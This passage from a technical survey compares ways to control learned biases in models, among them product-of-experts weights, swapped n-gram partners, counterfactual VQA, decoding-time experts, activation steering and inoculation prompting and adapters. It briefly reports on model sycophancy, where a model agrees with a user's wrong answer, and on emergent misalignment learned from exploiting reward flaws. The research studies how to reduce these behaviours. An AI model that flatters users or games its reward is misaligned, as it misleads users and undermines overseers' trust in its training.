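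A developer who has discarded the bias-only model may be able to rebuild it. In the two-step versions of the method, b depends only on the training data and the bias features, so retraining the bias-only model should give nearly the same predictions.

Each weight β controls only one modelled bias, so there is no weight for a shortcut that nobody modelled. The weight also scales everything the bias-only model learned, including any legitimate evidence. The bias features have to be available at inference, which is easy when the input has a separate hypothesis but harder in an open conversation, where nothing marks which words belong in the bias-only model's input. Because β is a number, typing "ignore negation words" doesn't change it unless another component translates the request into a setting.

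### A language model that keeps its partner

The closest working case comes from language modelling. Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *N-gram Is Back*, trained a neural language model in a product with a fixed 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, using counts from a collection of text. With z for the neural model's logits, the combined prediction is

softmax(z + α · log P_5-gram)

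Combining a 5-gram model with a neural model uses the same formula as PoE debiasing with a fixed bias weight, but for a different purpose. The 5-gram model holds useful knowledge that the neural model then doesn't have to learn, so both models stay in use at inference.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, adding the 5-gram model lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 22.2 to 21.3, although the 5-gram model's own perplexity was 116.4. Averaging the two models' probabilities gave 60.2, far worse than GPT-2 alone.

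To test whether they could customise the system, Li and colleagues trained one neural model on text from five domains and paired it with a different 5-gram model for each domain. The table compares the system's perplexity with that of a single GPT-2 and of separate GPT-2 models fine-tuned for each domain.

| Model | IT | Koran | Law | Medical | Subtitles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram alone | 95.9 | 35.5 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 102.0 | 54.6 |
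| GPT-2 | 66.5 | 35.3 | 9.9 | 15.2 | 77.3 | 40.9 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned per domain | 53.7 | 26.8 | 9.4 | 13.0 | 69.3 | 34.4 |
| One neural model, 5-gram swapped | 54.3 | 28.1 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 35.3 |

Swapping the 5-gram model gave most of the benefit of fine-tuning without changing the neural model's parameters, and it slightly outperformed fine-tuning on legal text. If this carried over to debiasing, a developer could replace a hypothesis-only model trained on image captions with one trained on medical notes, without retraining the main model.

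However, Li and colleagues switched the 5-gram model by domain during training as well as testing. The neural model had therefore been trained with every 5-gram model used in the test, and the experiment doesn't show that a developer could attach one from an unseen domain. Choosing the 5-gram model also supplies the system with the domain, which the single GPT-2 has to infer from the text. They chose α using validation data, so these results concern replacing the 5-gram model, not changing its weight after training.

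Their translation experiments suggest that keeping the partner can reduce accuracy somewhat. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, averaged 33.3 without a 5-gram model and 33.8 with one. It reached 34.0 when they lowered α to zero over the first 10,000 training steps, but a model trained that way no longer has a partner to swap. In summarisation, keeping α constant worked better.

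### Subtracting the question's influence

A bias-only model can also contain information that the finished system needs. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the color of bananas. The question biases the answer toward "yellow" even if the bananas in the picture are green, but it also usefully narrows the answer to colors. Discarding the question-only model removes this useful information along with the bias.

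They train a question-only branch alongside the branches that see the image, and keep it at test time. Each possible answer then gets the score

h(question, image, both together) − h(question, c, c)

where h combines the branches' scores and c is a learned constant that stands in for a missing branch. The first term is the model's normal score for the answer, and the second is its score from the question alone. The difference is what the image contributed.

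With a plain product, this subtraction would just give back log p, since (log p + log b) − log b = log p. It matters here because h isn't a simple sum. In one version, h is log σ(sum of the branch scores), with σ as in the reward model. For example, suppose there is no image-only branch, c is 0, and the image and question together add 1 to an answer's score. The subtraction then gives 0.81 if the answer's score from the question alone is −2, but only 0.08 if that score is 2. The same visual evidence therefore counts about ten times as much for an answer that the question made unlikely as for one it made likely.

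A second version of h has a weaker effect in the same direction. With BottomUpTopDown as the main model, it raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.7% on VQA-CP and from 63.5% to 63.7% on VQA v2. In the same comparison by Niu and colleagues, the learned mixture scored about a point lower on VQA-CP and 63.3% on VQA v2. Adding the entropy penalty raised its VQA-CP score but lowered its VQA v2 score to 56.4%. Opposing the question's bias raises a model's VQA-CP score, so the subtraction method's VQA v2 score is more reassuring.

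Niu and colleagues designed the subtraction for debiasing, but it also lets the developer choose between two scores from the same trained model, the normal score with the question's full influence and the score after subtraction. A weight on the subtracted term would in principle allow settings in between.

### Experts combined only at decoding

The methods so far train the models together or in sequence. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, leave the main language model untouched and combine it with two small language models when it writes. They fine-tune one small model on stereotyped sentences and the other on sentences that reverse the stereotypes. At each token, the combined distribution is

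P ∝ P_main · (P_anti-stereotype / P_stereotype)^β

If the anti-stereotype model gives "nurse" a probability of 10% after "The woman worked as a" and the stereotype model gives it 40%, the ratio is one quarter. Before rescaling, a weight of 1 divides the main model's probability for "nurse" by 4, a weight of 2 divides it by 16, and a weight of −1 multiplies it by 4.

A ratio also reduces the fluency problem caused by taking a product at every token. Both small models have learned ordinary grammar, so if each gives "old" a 90% probability after "22-year-", the ratio is 1 and the main model's probability for "old" changes only through rescaling.

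Tong and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 5. Language quality fell as the weight rose, and a weight of 1 gave the best compromise between language quality and less stereotyping. They measured stereotyping by how often a model ranks a stereotyped word above its opposite, so 50% is ideal. They measured language quality by how often the model ranks either of those words above an unrelated one.

| Main model | Bias | Stereotype score, before → after | Language score, before → after |
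|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Gender | 65.6 → 63.1 | 93.6 → 92.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Race | 61.4 → 50.1 | 92.4 → 90.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Religion | 62.6 → 46.9 | 90.5 → 87.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Gender | 67.3 → 62.4 | 94.9 → 92.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Race | 63.9 → 51.4 | 92.2 → 88.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Religion | 62.8 → 56.1 | 92.2 → 84.9 |

The method reduced stereotyping on this measure in every case, but only slightly for gender. Llama got worse on another measure, the distance between its next-word predictions for different groups, which grew for all three biases and rose from 10.0 to 28.3 for race. Each result comes from a single run.

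Replacing the anti-stereotype model with a small model that hadn't been fine-tuned lowered Llama's language score for race to 73.8. The stereotyped sentences came from Reddit, so dividing by a model trained on them probably penalised Reddit's writing style as well as the stereotypes. Two models trained on similar sentences would largely cancel that effect.

The weight also affects more than the bias it is named for. Small models trained on one kind of bias usually reduced stereotyping of the other kinds too. This helps with general debiasing, but a user who turned up the gender weight would also change how the model writes about race or religion.

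All three models must share a vocabulary, and the two small ones must run at every token. In these experiments, the small models together had about 70% to 80% as many parameters as the main model. Their relative overhead would be small with a much larger main model.

### Steering internal activations

Other methods change a language model's activations while it processes a prompt. Activations are the vectors that represent the text so far at each layer. If biased and unbiased answers tend to come with different activations, a developer can move the activations from those typical of one kind of answer towards those typical of the other.

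Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, steer the model's activations only when they detect bias. They train a linear classifier to recognise activations that precede a stereotyped answer. To compute a steering vector, they give the model 110 BBQ questions, each once with a stereotyped answer and once with a neutral one, and average the difference between the activations. When the classifier detects bias at a chosen middle layer, they add this vector to the activation of the prompt's last token.

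The table shows BBQ accuracy (%) without worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives the bias score on questions that the context does not answer (0 is ideal).

| Model | Original | Vector always on | Vector with detector | Bias score, original → with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32.2 | 39.3 | 46.3 | 2.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama-2 13B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 74.0 | 5.9 → −0.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 71.0 | 62.2 | 90.2 | 13.6 → 1.5 |
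| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 | 55.5 | 65.4 | 6.8 → 1.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.7 | 55.5 | 77.7 | 5.0 → 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 73.4 | 10.3 → 3.8 |

The detector helps. Without it, the vector lowered accuracy for Llama-3 and Mistral, probably because it pushes the model towards "not enough information" even when the context gives the answer. The printed results in that column are identical for the two Vicuna models, including the bias scores, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

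These gains are probably inflated, because the detector's training and validation data came from the same 58,492 BBQ questions used in the test. The results on other datasets are more informative. On UNQOVER, a set of questions about stereotypes, Llama-3's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0%. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to less stereotyped ones, no model improved by more than about 1.5 points. Accuracy on two sets of science questions changed by at most 0.2 points.

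In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of steering and tried both directions. They studied seven ways a prompt can mislead a model. One is sycophancy, where a model agrees with a wrong answer the user suggested. Others include an irrelevant fact and a fake earlier reply in which the model appears to have already chosen an answer.

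One study computed a steering direction for each bias by taking the difference between average activations on prompts where the misleading cue changed a correct answer and prompts where the model resisted it. It then subtracted a multiple of this direction at every layer, using the strength that corrected the most errors for each model while keeping at least 90% of the answers that were already correct.

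| Model | Strength | Cue-induced errors corrected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 4 | 20.1% | 94.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.25 | 15.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 8 | 14.6% | 97.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.1 | 13.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.1 | 7.4% | 96.4% |

Steering in random directions at the same strength corrected under 5% of the errors, so the effect is real, but it still left at least four in five errors uncorrected. Stronger steering corrected more, reaching 29% of Llama's errors at a strength of 0.5. That setting presumably also lost more than a tenth of Llama's correct answers, since Gupta and colleagues would otherwise have chosen it.

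Control was also uneven across directions. Steering away from the bias lowered the probability of the misleading answer by up to 42 percentage points across the models, but steering towards it raised that probability by at most 7 points. The directions for different biases were not independent either. On Llama, steering with another bias's direction corrected 22% of errors on average, compared with 29% for the bias's own direction.

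All of these tests required a single-letter answer with no reasoning first. In a pilot with reasoning, Gupta and colleagues found a much weaker direction that was mostly unrelated to the one they had used. This is a serious limitation for models that reason before they answer.

Lamb and colleagues object that steering requires access to a model's activations during inference and a separate calculation for each behaviour. Someone using a model through a company's website doesn't have that access unless the company provides a setting. Steering could still suit PoE models, because Mendelson and Belinkov found that debiased models still represent word overlap. Neither steering study used a main model trained with a product of experts, so it is not yet known whether a steering vector could make such a model use the overlap shortcut again.

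### Asking for the bias during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt instead of the finished model. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, trains on data that show the trait, and leaves the instruction out after training. Tan and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in separate papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. For the running example, the added instruction might be "Assume that a hypothesis containing 'not' contradicts the premise."

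Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction reduces the pressure on the model to learn the trait in general, because the prompted model already shows it. Suppose a model gives a shortcut answer a probability of 10% without the instruction and 80% with it. If that answer is the training target, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of 0.9 without the instruction and 0.2 with it.

Inoculation prompting resembles PoE, where a bias-only model that predicts the answer also reduces the training pressure on the main model. But inoculation prompting does not multiply predictions, and the reduction depends on how the main model itself responds to the instruction. Wichers and colleagues therefore predict that instructions that elicit more of the unwanted behaviour before training will leave less of it afterwards.

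*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in earlier work, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that a model learns from narrow training, in this case from exploiting flaws in its reward.

Unlike PoE training, inoculation prompting may also leave the trait available on request. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculated model might learn to show the trait only when the context triggers it. In principle, a user could then bring the trait back by repeating the instruction used in training.

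Riché and colleagues found that other prompts can also bring the trait back if they share keywords with the training instruction, have a similar structure or even state the opposite. An instruction not to rely on the word "not" might therefore restore the shortcut it is meant to prevent. This kind of control is unreliable because a focus instruction has to work in the direction it states.

The method also fails if no prompt can produce the trait beforehand, and it can suppress traits that the developer wants. When Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against writing in Spanish, they also changed how strongly it learned to write in capital letters, and they don't know why.

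Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They train an inoculation adapter on data showing only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real task with the first attached. They then discard the first. The steps follow the same order as two-step PoE training, but the two parts combine inside the model's layers rather than at its output.

In one experiment, the task data were French answers that encouraged dangerous sports, and the goal was to teach the model to answer in French without making it harmful in general. The inoculation adapter reduced harmful behaviour more than inoculation prompting did, and the model used a similar amount of French with either method. Another experiment encoded French answers in a cipher that the model couldn't yet write. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning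 the cipher, but it still learned the cipher with inoculation prompting.

Across nine experiments, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting. A version with a learned gate, which adjusts the adapter's influence for each input much as the learned mixture adjusts the bias weight, kept more of the wanted traits. The averages are too uncertain to tell how much better adapters are overall.

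The basic adapter left fewer and much weaker unintended triggers than inoculation prompting, which makes the finished model more predictable but also harder to steer back. A developer could keep the inoculation adapter and reattach it at a chosen strength, similar to keeping b and setting β. Riché and colleagues remove the adapter before testing, so they have no results on how well this works.

### Comparing the options

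| Method | What the developer must have in advance | Extra cost at inference | Range of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep b and set β | Bias features and labels | One bias-only model per bias | Continuous, in theory |
| Swap the n-gram partner | Text from each domain | An n-gram prediction for every token | A choice among partners used in training |
| Subtract the question's influence | The part of the input that carries the bias | One extra branch | With or without subtraction |
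| Combine experts at decoding | Stereotyped and reversed sentences, shared vocabulary | Two small models at every token | Continuous, tested from 0 to 5 |
| Steer activations | Contrasting examples and access to activations | A vector addition, sometimes a detector | Continuous, but weaker towards the bias |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that produces the trait | None | Triggers that are hard to predict |
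| Inoculation adapters | Data that show only the trait | None if discarded | Untested if kept |

Every method requires the bias to be specified beforehand, as features, example sentences or a prompt. Developers can add activation steering and decoding-time experts to an existing model. These two methods also need less data than PoE training. Decoding-time experts need about 500 to 1,000 sentences for each small model, and the FairSteer vector needed 110 questions, though FairSteer's detector needed tens of thousands of examples.

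Developers set most of these controls as numbers or switches, and the only one that works through a prompt is unreliable. FIT is still better for someone who wants to name a feature in ordinary language, but it requires training on focus labels. In the earlier interview example, a setting outside the prompt would be safer, because the developer could change β for an audit without letting text in the transcript change it.
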